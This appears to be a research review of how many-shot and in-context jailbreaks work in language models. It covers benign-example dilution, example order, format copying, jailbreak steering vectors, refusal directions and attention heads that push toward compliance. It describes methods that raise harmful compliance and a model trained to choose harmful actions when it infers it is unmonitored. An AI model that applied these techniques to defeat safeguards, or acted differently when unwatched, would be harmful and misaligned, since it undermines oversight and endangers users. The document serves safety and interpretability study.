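The dilution in Llama and Gemma is large. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is tiny and would raise a 10% compliance rate to about 11%. The evidence for it is also weaker than its p-value of 0.011 suggests, because the roughly 42,000 responses behind each coefficient reuse the same 1,404 questions and so aren't independent. Dai and Patel conjecture that OpenAI trained the model against long runs of harmful examples but not against mixtures.

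With 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, Llama's compliance was 10.5 percentage points lower than on a clean prompt, even though the assistant complied in all 64 examples. The coefficient does not show this drop. Llama's training may partly explain it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations, so the model may have learned to refuse more often when it detects such demonstrations. With mostly harmful examples, compliance still rose above the clean rate.

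*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* also reports results that point towards dilution. It tests seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. In the text-only condition, adding four benign examples to four harmful ones reduced harmful compliance in every model, by 0.6 to 8.0 points. The smallest gaps are within the noise. The comparison is also less clean than Dai and Patel's, because some of the benign examples may be refusals. The paper describes evidence for safe behaviour as "refusal-style responses".

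However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that harmless examples raised harmful compliance in Llama models at least as much as harmful ones did, and attributed this to a general tendency to respond. Their prompts also contained an instruction that pushed the model towards harmful answers, which could explain why their result differs from the others. Still, it is not settled that dilution occurs in Llama with every kind of prompt.

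### What the three accounts can make of this

The results for Llama, OLMo and Gemma don't fit the simplest version of the task account, in which every answered question contributes equally to a single comply signal. The narrow task remains possible, and it may even predict dilution, because benign examples could take some of a head's limited attention away from the harmful ones. In the toy model of Anil and colleagues, with a start marker that draws as much attention as 20 examples, 32 harmful examples would receive 62% of the attention on their own and 38% once 32 benign ones were added. OLMo's flat result would require its heads to attend mostly to the harmful examples. That is possible, given that function-vector heads favour clear examples over ambiguous ones, but it means the narrow task is compatible with both dilution and a flat result, so it doesn't strongly predict either.

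On the refusal account, we would expect benign examples to have no effect, because the model has little reason to refuse a harmless request and answering one therefore doesn't weaken refusal. The OLMo results fit this well. To explain the Llama and Gemma results, benign examples would have to restore refusal somehow, perhaps because a dangerous question stands out more in a conversation about ordinary things. The results count against the idea that long prompts work by drawing attention away from the final request, since benign examples also lengthen the prompt and should have raised compliance.

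Dai and Patel offer something like the persona account. They suggest that benign examples reinforce a "helpful and harmless" assistant in Llama and Gemma, even though the conversations mostly have nothing to do with safety. This is plausible, but dilution fits a persona with bad traits much better than one that merely can't refuse. An over-obliging assistant would explain how to bake bread just as an ordinary one would, so in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues the explanation shouldn't count as evidence against an over-obliging persona. A malicious character might be less likely to give friendly and competent help, in which case benign examples would count against a malicious persona. But it is a little odd that the model would infer such a character here, because the same altered model wrote both the benign and the harmful answers, presumably in much the same tone.

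*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* includes this counter-evidence in its equations. It treats the model as switching between a safe and a harmful mode, where each benign example subtracts some amount from the log odds of the harmful mode. This describes dilution well, but it doesn't explain why the amount would be near zero in OLMo, or why it would have the opposite sign earlier in OLMo's training.

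### A general comply signal that disappears in training

OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of their models, which let Dai and Patel repeat the regression at three stages of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The third is reinforcement learning, which produces the final model.

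After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092. By the same conversion as above, 32 benign examples would raise compliance from 50% to 58%. The coefficient was −0.011 after DPO and −0.012 after reinforcement learning, and neither value differed significantly from zero.

At the earlier stage, seeing an assistant answer harmless questions made the model more likely to answer harmful ones. This is the study's best evidence for anything like a general comply task, but the refusal and persona accounts can also explain it. On the refusal account, refusal may at first be so entangled with general cooperativeness that encouraging cooperation weakens refusal. Dai and Patel give a similar explanation. On the persona account, the model would have started with a loosely defined cooperative character and later acquired a more specific one. The model's behaviour doesn't show which of these explanations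 is right.

DPO may have had this effect because it trains the model on contrasting answers. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the useful signal at this stage as coming mainly from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. Pairing a refusal with a compliant answer to the same harmful request would show the model the difference between refusing and complying, which training by imitation might blur. But the DPO stage also changed the training data, and the demonstrations in this experiment were earlier turns of a conversation, so any change in how the model handles long conversations could have had the same effect. The finding comes from one model and one training run.

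Preference optimisation does not make models safer in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found samples that teach compliance with unsafe requests in Dolci, the data for OLMo 3's later training, and reports that robustness to jailbreaks got worse through DPO. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller OLMo 3 7B on single requests without demonstrations, and found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both of the training branches it compared. In the ordinary chat branch, the rate on one benchmark was 4.8% for the supervised version and 9.8% for the final version. A model could therefore stop responding to benign examples while becoming less safe on a prompt without examples.

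OLMo 2 7B, an older OLMo model, shows almost the reverse of the pattern Dai and Patel found. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report that after DPO the model complied with about 7% of harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the rate was near zero with or without the instruction. They traced the behaviour to preference pairs that wrongly marked the compliant answer to a harmful request as the better one. When they swapped the labels on the most suspect pairs and retrained the model, the behaviour fell by 78%. So whether DPO separates harmless cues from harmful compliance depends on which answers the preference pairs mark as better.

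### The order of the examples

The order of the examples had a large effect, though none of the three hypotheses involves order. With 32 benign and 32 harmful examples, Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when the harmful ones came last and least when the benign ones did. Mixing the two kinds throughout gave results in between. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but hardly changed it in GPT-OSS-20B. Compliance was similar whether the harmful examples came at the start or in the middle, which suggests that the effect depends on whether any of them are close to the final question.

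Dai and Patel put the benign examples first in the regression experiment, as far from the question as possible, so the regression probably measured their effect at its weakest. OLMo's coefficient of about zero might well become negative if the benign examples came last. The study can't show whether the 13-point drop in OLMo comes from benign examples being near the question or from harmful ones being far away.

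The effect of example order is hard to explain on any account in which evidence simply adds up. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues gives no reason for recent examples to count for more. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* concludes that placement doesn't matter, but its test spread the same examples over several turns of dialogue instead of one prompt, and didn't compare harmful-first with harmful-last. The task account explains order effects somewhat better, because the weights that function-vector heads give to examples depend on position as well as content. A persona could also shift during a conversation, which would make the latest answers the best guide to the current persona.

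### Copying the format without complying

A model might learn the style of the demonstrated answers without becoming more likely to comply. To measure the two effects separately, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase, either the neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful agreement to help, and recorded how often the model copied it.

Llama copied "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals. When the examples opened with the cheerful agreement, Llama also opened 51.5% of its refusals with it before declining. In the condition where Llama complied less than on a clean prompt, it still nearly always copied the neutral phrase. Gemma, by contrast, used the agreement in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo fell between the two.

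For Llama, this counts against the idea that copying heads cause harmful compliance by supplying the opening words of a compliant reply, because the model refused even though those words were there. Still, demonstrations that began with the agreement raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo. In Gemma they lowered it by 19 to 23 points, possibly because the phrase made the examples look suspicious.

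Dai and Patel interpret Gemma's refusal as an override in which the model discards whatever format it has learned once refusal is triggered. That would fit the refusal account, and it would also mean that a task vector could be present in the hidden state of a model that refuses. A more mundane explanation is that Gemma's training fixed the first few words of its refusals so firmly that it could not open them any other way. Neither model gives the persona account much support. That account suggests that a model's manner and its willingness to help should change together. They roughly do in Gemma, but a stock phrase is very weak evidence about character, and in Llama they don't.

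An agreeable opening is poor evidence of a comply vector in Llama, because the model may copy the format and then refuse. An experimenter has to judge the full reply.

The experiment measured only what the models wrote, and Dai and Patel leave open whether the change at DPO reflects a change in the model's representations. Their rewritten requests could help test this. An experimenter could subtract the FV heads' average output after the rewritten examples from their average output after the harmful ones. Format, sentence structure and general helpfulness should largely cancel, leaving whatever is specific to answering harmful requests. If adding this difference to a clean prompt raised harmful compliance even after its refusal and harm components were removed, the narrow task would become a serious candidate.

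## Whether vectors taken from jailbreak prompts carry compliance into clean prompts

The most direct test of the task account would be to extract a function vector or task vector from harmful demonstrations, insert it while a model processes a harmful request without demonstrations, and see whether the model complies. A limited search of research preprints on 5 December 2026 found no such test, though one may still exist because the search did not cover blogs, forums or news. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* similarly reported in June 2026 that studies of the mechanism behind in-context learning and steering typically look at generic tasks, personas or direct control of the model.

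*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* measures how far harmful demonstrations move a request's representation, but it doesn't transfer that movement to a clean prompt. Its defence appends one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt, which substantially reduced the success of attacks that work through context. If the effects of harmful examples simply added up, one safe example should hardly matter against a long run of them. The safe example may work because it comes last, given how much the order of examples mattered in Dai and Patel's experiments.

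The nearest evidence comes from vectors of other kinds, above all from jailbreaks that mostly contain no demonstrations.

### How to compute a jailbreak vector

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The types included role-play, rules about style, requests buried among harmless tasks, and optimised suffixes. For each type that worked on a given model, they ran the model on the same requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in hidden states:

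$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\left[\,h(J_j(q)) - h(q)\,\right]$$

Here $q$ is a harmful request, $J_j(q)$ is the same request with jailbreak $j$ applied, $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the instruction, and $D$ is a set of 282 requests. The subtraction cancels most of what the model computes about the request and leaves what the jailbreak adds. This includes any shift towards compliance, but also the format, length and topic of the added text.

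A jailbreak vector comes from the whole hidden state, so it is closer to the averaged hidden state that Todd and colleagues started with than to a function vector. Ball and colleagues also intervened more broadly, applying their vectors at every token position rather than only at the last.

The main experiments used four older chat models that jailbreaks break easily: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. In all four, every jailbreak vector had a positive cosine similarity with every other, and the averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 between models. To see what such a number means, suppose that each vector consists of a shared part $s$ and a private part $u_j$ that is unrelated to anything else, and that the private parts have equal length. The similarity between any two vectors is then

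$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|u\|^2}$$

so a value of 0.49 to 0.66 would mean that the shared part makes up between half and two thirds of each vector's squared length. That is a lot for attacks as different as a role-play and a string of gibberish.

Hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the prompt, so Ball and colleagues added two control vectors for comparison. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak, and the other from contrasting happy with sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, although the difference was smaller in MPT. Some of the similarity among jailbreak vectors could still come from prompt length and added instructions, because most jailbreaks surround the request with extra text, while translation hardly changes its length.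 Putting harmless requests into the same templates and subtracting the resulting vectors would control for this.

### Blocking jailbreaks by subtraction

If different jailbreaks share a mechanism, subtracting a vector taken from one type should also block the others. To test this, Ball and colleagues chose 20 successful attacks of each type that had not contributed to the vectors, and subtracted one vector at a time while the model answered. Averaged over all the vectors, 2.3% of the attacks still worked in Vicuna 13B, 2.4% in Vicuna 7B, 0.1% in Qwen and 4.5% in MPT. The least effective vector in any of these models left 13.9% of attacks working. The vector from optimised suffixes blocked every attack in the three models where they could compute it.

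The result held in three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak. After subtraction, at most 5% of attacks still worked in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and 9–18% in Llama 3.2 3B. These tests were much smaller, with 37 to 50 attacks per model and only two or three types of jailbreak.

So a vector from one jailbreak reliably blocks very different ones. But this is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks, and weaker still for a comply task. Suppose that a jailbreak vector contains some push against refusal, along with other material $u$:

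$$v = -k\,\hat{r} + u, \qquad h - v = h + k\,\hat{r} - u$$

When $k$ is positive, subtracting $v$ adds $k$ units of the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ to the hidden state. Arditi and colleagues found that adding this direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Subtracting $v$ could therefore stop an attack that works in some different way.

Breaking a jailbreak is also easier than creating one. A random vector of the same length stopped 29–43% of the attacks in the four main models, often by making the answers incoherent. In one case, every answer was just a line break, which counted as a blocked attack. The jailbreak vectors blocked far more attacks and usually produced a direct refusal. But subtracting them also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 2.8 points in Vicuna and MPT, up to 5 points in the Llama models and 16 points in Qwen, where blocking had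 worked almost perfectly.

Adding the vector is the more informative test because the model starts out refusing. A vector that merely disrupts the model can easily spoil a useful answer to a dangerous request, but it is unlikely to produce one.

### Causing compliance by addition

The addition experiment matters most for whether compliance can move to a clean prompt, but Ball and colleagues report it only briefly, in an appendix. They added each vector while the model processed 70 harmful requests without jailbreak text. Depending on the vector, 34–83% of answers were harmful in Vicuna 13B, 43–89% in Vicuna 7B, 27–93% in Qwen and 41–69% in MPT. Random vectors produced harmful answers in 0–19% of cases.

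One jailbreak type presents the request as part of a data-formatting task and includes a few examples of inappropriate requests with answers. Its vector is the study's nearest equivalent to a vector from harmful demonstrations.

| Model | Jailbreak with examples in the prompt | Its vector added to clean requests | Random vector added to clean requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 92.6% | 65.7% | 2.9% |
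| Vicuna 7B | 97.2% | 74.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 85.8% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| MPT 7B | 99.4% | 44.3% | 18.6% |

The first two columns show that the vector alone recovered roughly 70–90% of the prompt's effect in the first three models and 45% in MPT. For comparison, Hendel and colleagues' task vectors kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that benign demonstrations produce. A vector taken from a prompt with harmful demonstrations can evidently carry much of that prompt's effect into a clean prompt. This is the best existing support for one prediction of the task account.

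The vector mixes the effects of the examples with those of the prompt's unusual format and its excuse for the harmful content, so the result doesn't show that the examples are responsible. Other jailbreaks in the study contain no examples, and their vectors did about as well. In Vicuna 13B, six vectors from other jailbreak types produced more harmful answers than this one. If the vector carried a comply task learned from examples, we would have to explain why a vector from an optimised suffix, which contains no examples, was more effective in all three models.

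The rates may be somewhat too high. For the subtraction experiments, the researchers checked the answers by hand as well as with an automatic judge. For addition, they relied on two automatic judges and took the higher score. This method failed in at least one relevant case, where it scored the jailbreak with examples as succeeding every time in Llama 3 8B, although the model was only repeating the question. Such errors could explain some of the gap between a jailbreak vector and a random one, since a random vector is less likely to make a model repeat the question, but they probably can't explain all of it.

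Some of the vectors worked better than the prompts they came from. A jailbreak that hides the request among writing tasks succeeded on 30% of requests in Qwen, but its vector produced harmful answers to 84% of the clean requests. Ball and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length before steering to compare them fairly, so a vector may have pushed the model harder than its prompt does. Alternatively, the prompt may contain material that interferes with the jailbreak, and averaging may remove it. In either case, these vectors do not simply reproduce what happens during the jailbreak.

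The published results on adding vectors all come from the four models that are easy to jailbreak. The prompt with examples worked on only 3.1% of requests in Llama 2 13B and 1.1% in Llama 3.2 3B. Many-shot jailbreaking uses far more examples, and Ball and colleagues note that it may work through quite different processes, which they leave to later research.

### How much of the effect is suppressed harmfulness

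On the refusal account, so many jailbreak vectors are similar because they all suppress the same signal. To look for this signal, Ball and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with nearly the same words. They took the average difference in hidden states between the two versions and called it the harmfulness vector. In every model except MPT, it pointed moderately against the jailbreak vectors. The harmfulness signal rose steeply towards the end of harmful requests that had no jailbreak, and was lower at that point with every type of jailbreak.

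The vector's name may be misleading, because it could be largely a refusal direction. The researchers took it from the fixed markers that close the user's turn, as an earlier version of the paper states explicitly (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024). Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states there mostly reflect whether the model will refuse, rather than whether the request is harmful. Adding the vector also made models refuse harmless questions, such as one about gardening. A second version of the vector, averaged over all tokens of the instruction, led to similar conclusions but showed weaker suppression in most models.

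The amount of suppression didn't match how often a jailbreak succeeded. The two jailbreaks that lowered the signal most were not the most effective ones, and in Qwen a role-play attack that lowered it relatively little succeeded on 96% of requests. A certain drop may be enough for a jailbreak to succeed, with any further drop adding nothing. Or suppression may accompany a jailbreak without causing its success. Ball and colleagues raised this possibility in the 2024 version, where they described their evidence as correlational.

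The 2026 version adds a causal test, which removes the part of each jailbreak vector along the harmfulness direction and repeats the subtraction experiment with the remainder. If jailbreaks work by suppressing harmfulness, subtracting the remainder should no longer block them. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked, on average over all vectors and for the jailbreak with examples.

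| Model | All jailbreak vectors | All residual vectors | Vector from the jailbreak with examples | Its residual | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 3.1% | 70.8% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 13.2% | 71.4% |

The Vicuna 13B result strongly supports the refusal account. The vector from the prompt with harmful examples blocked jailbreaks no better than a random vector once the researchers had removed a single direction from it. The Vicuna 7B result is nearly as strong. In Qwen and especially MPT, the residual vector still blocked most attacks, so it must contain something else that blocks jailbreaks. Llama 2 13B resembles Vicuna, with an increase from 0% to 58.3%. The Llama 3 8B result is less clear, because the paper's summary gives 35.4%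 for the residual vectors, while its detailed results, which cover only two vectors, average 18.8%.

Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressed harmfulness is a central shared mechanism in almost all of the models, but not the only one. That seems right, though the remainder need not be a comply task. They caution that one contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may not capture everything the model represents about harm, so some of that representation could remain in the residual.

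Removing the harmfulness direction barely reduced the similarity between jailbreak vectors, but in most models it greatly reduced their ability to block each other's attacks. The harmfulness component must therefore account for much of the vectors' effect, even though it is a small part of what they share. Much of the remaining similarity may arise because the vectors all come from prompts with extra text. High similarity between a benign function vector and a vector from harmful demonstrations would therefore be weak evidence that they have the same effect.

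These experiments only subtracted vectors. A more informative test of the comply task would add the residual of a vector from harmful demonstrations to clean requests. If Vicuna 13B went back to refusing while Qwen continued to comply, the two models would probably differ in how much of the jailbreak's effect depends on refusal.

### Vectors computed after several examples

Bigelow and colleagues, whose persona experiments tested how examples and steering combine, ordinarily computed their steering vectors from a single question followed by "Yes" or "No". In an exploratory experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with the psychopathy questions, they put up to 128 examples before that question and computed the vector again. With the vectors at equal length, every vector with examples had a weaker effect than the one without. This seems to be the opposite of what the task account predicts, which is that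 a vector taken after many demonstrations should work better than one taken after a few, at least until the signal levels off.

Some details weaken this result. Among vectors taken from prompts with examples, the effect grew slightly as the number of examples increased. The vectors also became much longer after the first example, then continued to lengthen slowly in most layers. The comparison removed this difference by scaling all the vectors to the original length, whereas a function vector keeps its natural length, which contributes to its effect. The direction also changed abruptly, with similarity to the original vector dropping as soon as one example preceded the question.

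A more basic problem is that the method probably cancels the very thing that the task account is about. In symbols, with $x_N$ for the examples, $q$ for the question, and $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ for the answers that do and don't match the persona, the vector is

$$d_N = \mathbb{E}\left[h(x_N, q, y^{+})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h(x_N, q, y^{-})\right]$$

The description suggests that the same examples precede both answers. If so, the subtraction removes anything they add to both hidden states. Suppose the hidden state is the sum of a part $g(x_N)$ that depends on the examples and a part that depends on the question and answer. Then $g(x_N)$ cancels out of $d_N$, however much of the task or persona it contains, leaving the difference between giving one answer and giving the other. That difference may well become less distinctive once the examples have made one answer expected.

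To measure what the examples contribute, an experimenter would have to keep the question fixed and vary the examples:

$$g_N = \mathbb{E}\left[h(x_N^{+}, q)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h(x_N^{-}, q)\right]$$

Here $x_N^{+}$ are examples that match the persona and $x_N^{-}$ are examples that don't. This is much closer to how researchers extract function vectors. The finding by Bigelow and colleagues, which they call counter-intuitive and leave unexplained, is therefore only a mild reason to doubt the task account. It shows that adding demonstrations to a prompt doesn't necessarily improve a steering vector, and that the choice of contrast can determine the result. The finding comes from one model and one set of questions with one-word answers.

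### Vectors found by search

An experimenter can also obtain a vector by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations. She picks one prompt and a target reply, then adjusts the vector until adding it to the model's activations makes that reply likely. Dunefsky's post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests whether a vector fitted to one prompt also works on others.

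Vectors taken from jailbreak prompts sometimes carry compliance into clean prompts. In two small chat models, the best vectors overcame refusal on more than 90% of a standard set of harmful requests, although each had been fitted to a single request. But only three of the 24 vectors in the first model exceeded 70%, and success depended heavily on which request was used for fitting. In the second model, forcing the reply to open with an agreeable phrase, without any vector, overcame refusal on 30% of the requests, so the vector must have done more than make a particular opening likely. Todd and colleagues similarly asked whether their antonym vector did more than make particular outputs likely.

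A second test in the post shows why it helps to check both addition and subtraction. It used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to choose harmful actions when a prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it. Those researchers had tried a vector from contrasting prompts, but both adding and subtracting it caused harmful choices, so it can't have simply controlled how harmful the model's choices were. The best vector from the search had opposite effects when added and subtracted. Adding it changed 93.4% of benign choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of harmful choices to benign ones. The corresponding rates for changes in the wrong direction were 1.1% and 15.9%.

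These results make it plausible that one fixed vector can carry compliance across many requests, but they do not show that harmful demonstrations produce such a vector. An optimiser can select any direction that produces compliance, whether or not the model ever uses it on a real prompt. A vector extracted from demonstrations comes from what the model computed while processing them, so the same rate of compliance would be stronger evidence that harmful demonstrations produce such a vector.

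### One mechanism or many

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that jailbreaks do not all share a common representation. If they are right, results from other jailbreaks may not apply to harmful demonstrations. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods, including multi-shot jailbreaks, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the hidden state at the prompt's last token whether an attempt would succeed. On kinds of attack they had seen in training, the probes reached more than 80% accuracy in three of five models and at least 70% in the other two.

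The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn and tested the probes on it. Mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The probes transferred consistently well only in Ministral 8B, a model with little safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

This conflicts with the jailbreak vector results less than it seems to. A probe learns whatever best separates successes from failures in its training data, which may be a cue specific to those attacks even if a weaker common cue also exists. Ball and colleagues also compared requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed. Two attacks could lower the same refusal signal and still fail for different reasons. Successes were also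 scarce in some models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the median attack worked 2% of the time and the best one 14%, which leaves few positive cases to learn from.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Some probes were linear, meaning that each used a single direction, while others could combine features in more complicated ways. The non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects, and the strongest interventions nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests. If compliance depends on features non-linearly, the intervention needed may vary with the model's current state, and a fixed vector, such as a function vector, could miss part of the effect. Even so, the fixed vectors in Vicuna and Qwen much more than doubled the rate of harmful answers, so a single vector can evidently steer some models even if they encode compliance non-linearly.

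Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, give a different kind of evidence against a single jailbreak region. They projected hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B onto three dimensions and found that seven families of jailbreak were in different places, some overlapping with harmless prompts. Partly for this reason, they built a defence that does not steer towards any fixed direction, and it outperformed the steering-based defences they compared it with. They acknowledge that the plots alone can't show whether a shared safety direction exists.

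The plots are weak evidence because principal component analysis, the method behind them, finds the directions along which the data vary most. A role-play and a coded message differ greatly, so those differences are likely to dominate the picture even if both prompts also move the model a short way along the same refusal direction. In their 2024 version, Ball and colleagues found much the same clustering by type of attack when they applied the method to the differences between prompts with and without a jailbreak. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average of all points, which removes the shift that every jailbreak has in common. Yet vectors from these clusters blocked one another's attacks almost completely.

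## Whether the attention heads for benign tasks are also the heads for compliance

If harmful demonstrations teach a model to comply in the same way that benign demonstrations teach it to give antonyms, the attention heads that carry the antonym task should also affect whether a chat model answers a dangerous request. Researchers have studied function vector (FV) heads and the heads behind refusal or compliance, but apparently never in the same experiment. Seven searches of research preprints on 5 December 2026 found no study comparing the two, though one may exist elsewhere on the web.

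*How Alignment Routes* (2026) summarises earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who traced safety behaviour to a small number of attention heads, and by Chu and colleagues, who separated candidate heads for detecting harm from candidates for refusing. The evidence on whether any of these heads are also function vector heads is indirect.

### Heads for instructions and heads for demonstrations

Either a few examples or a written instruction can prompt a model to name a country's capital. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether both methods produce the same function vector. They followed Todd and colleagues' procedure but replaced the demonstrations with instructions. In place of shuffled examples, they used unrelated text of similar length and probability, such as random tokens, encyclopedia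 passages or instructions for other tasks.

The tests covered 50 datasets, mainly with the base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the best models, adding an instruction function vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for demonstrations had only seven heads in common in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. This is still well above chance, since the 8B model has 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average.

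Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests they carry partly different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues also chose heads on one kind of prompt and recorded their outputs on the other. The vectors were generally better when heads were chosen on instructions and outputs recorded on demonstrations than the other way around, so instruction heads seem to capture some of the information in demonstrations.

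This matters for jailbreaks because a harmful request is itself an instruction. Instruction heads may therefore already carry the task "explain how to do this", and the demonstrations may only weaken refusal. Alternatively, the demonstrations could act partly through the instruction heads. A study that follows the standard procedure of selecting FV heads only on demonstration prompts could miss both possibilities.

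In OLMo 2 7B, demonstration FVs worked at every training stage, including in the base model. Instruction FVs became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, while reinforcement learning changed little. Developers usually train refusal in these stages too, so it probably develops alongside instruction FVs, but that doesn't show that the two share heads. The tasks also had short answers and nothing to refuse, so the vectors encode which task to do rather than whether to comply.

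### Recognising a task and learning its mapping

FV heads may also serve more than one purpose. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) divides in-context learning into task recognition and task learning. In a prompt that labels film reviews, task recognition is working out that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and task learning is working out which label fits which review.

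They scored each head on both. Let $a$ be the head's output, $u_y$ the direction that makes the model more likely to produce label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space spanned by all the label directions. With $y^*$ for the correct label, the scores are

$$\mathrm{TR}(a) = \|Pa\| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TL}(a) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\|Pa\|}$$

The recognition score TR is high when much of the head's output lies in the space of possible labels. The learning score TL is high when that part of the output favours the correct label over the others.

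Yang and colleagues then removed the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but the model still mostly answered with one of the labels. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect.

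A comply task seems to need recognition more than learning, because examples about other questions can't teach the model the answer to a new one. They can only teach it that an answer, rather than a refusal, should come next. If so, a defender who suppressed the recognition heads would probably damage many few-shot tasks at once, because those heads were largely the same across the seven datasets, while learning heads varied widely.

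The analogy with classification is loose because compliance has no fixed set of labels. A recognition score based on opening words could pick out heads that copy a format, and Dai and Patel found that Llama often copied an agreeable opening and then refused. Yang and colleagues tested an open-ended task, writing a positive or negative film review, and found that vectors from learning heads worked better than vectors from recognition heads. A long answer to a dangerous request resembles a review more than a label. An experimenter could test whether recognition is enough by pairing each harmful question in the demonstrations with the answer to a different one. If it is, the mismatch should make little difference to compliance.

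It is also unclear which of these heads are FV heads. Yang and colleagues found that recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, and they cite Yin and Steinhardt as showing that induction heads overlap strongly with FV heads. But *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports little overlap between the top induction heads and the top FV heads, so the recognition heads can't be assumed to be FV heads.

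### Competition between answering and refusing

A comply signal would have to compete with refusal inside the model. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found attention heads with opposing effects on a jailbreak in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The jailbreak exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They called a head a safety head if removing it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if removing it made it succeed less often.

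The opposition is partly built into these definitions, so amplifying the heads was a useful test. On one set of requests, the attack worked 58% of the time in Llama 2. Amplifying three safety heads lowered this to 16%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 92%. Two other sets of requests showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that two influences compete in this attack. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that harmful text had much more effect when the prompt invited the model to continue it. However, nobody has shown that the continuation heads are FV heads.

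Safety heads had different functions in Llama 2 and Qwen. Deng and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing by using an inverted question like the one Zhao and colleagues devised. Without its safety heads, Llama 2 recognised 51.5% of harmful requests, down from 89.0%. Qwen still recognised 97.1% without its safety heads, so they seem to carry out refusals rather than detect harm. An overlap between FV heads and safety heads could therefore mean different things in different models.

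*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) similarly reports that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models work against refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link to a benign task. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge. The model often refused these questions when they were open-ended, but almost never when it had to choose a lettered answer. An instruction about the answer's format triggered the effect without any demonstrations.

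The researchers ranked heads by how much they promoted the answer letters and removed the top ten. On questions that the model usually refused when asked in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%. The probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, compared with the roughly 1.2% expected if the lost probability had spread over all other words in proportion to their original probabilities. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. So the heads that help the model choose a letter, a harmless task, also seem to suppress refusal.

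But 5% is still low, and one opening word is a rough measure of refusal. The effect was also weaker in Qwen3-8B. Epifantsev and colleagues selected heads that directly promote particular letters, whereas FV heads may act through later layers. Their result makes it more plausible that benign tasks and compliance share heads, but it doesn't show that FV heads are involved.

### Experiments that measure both safety and ability

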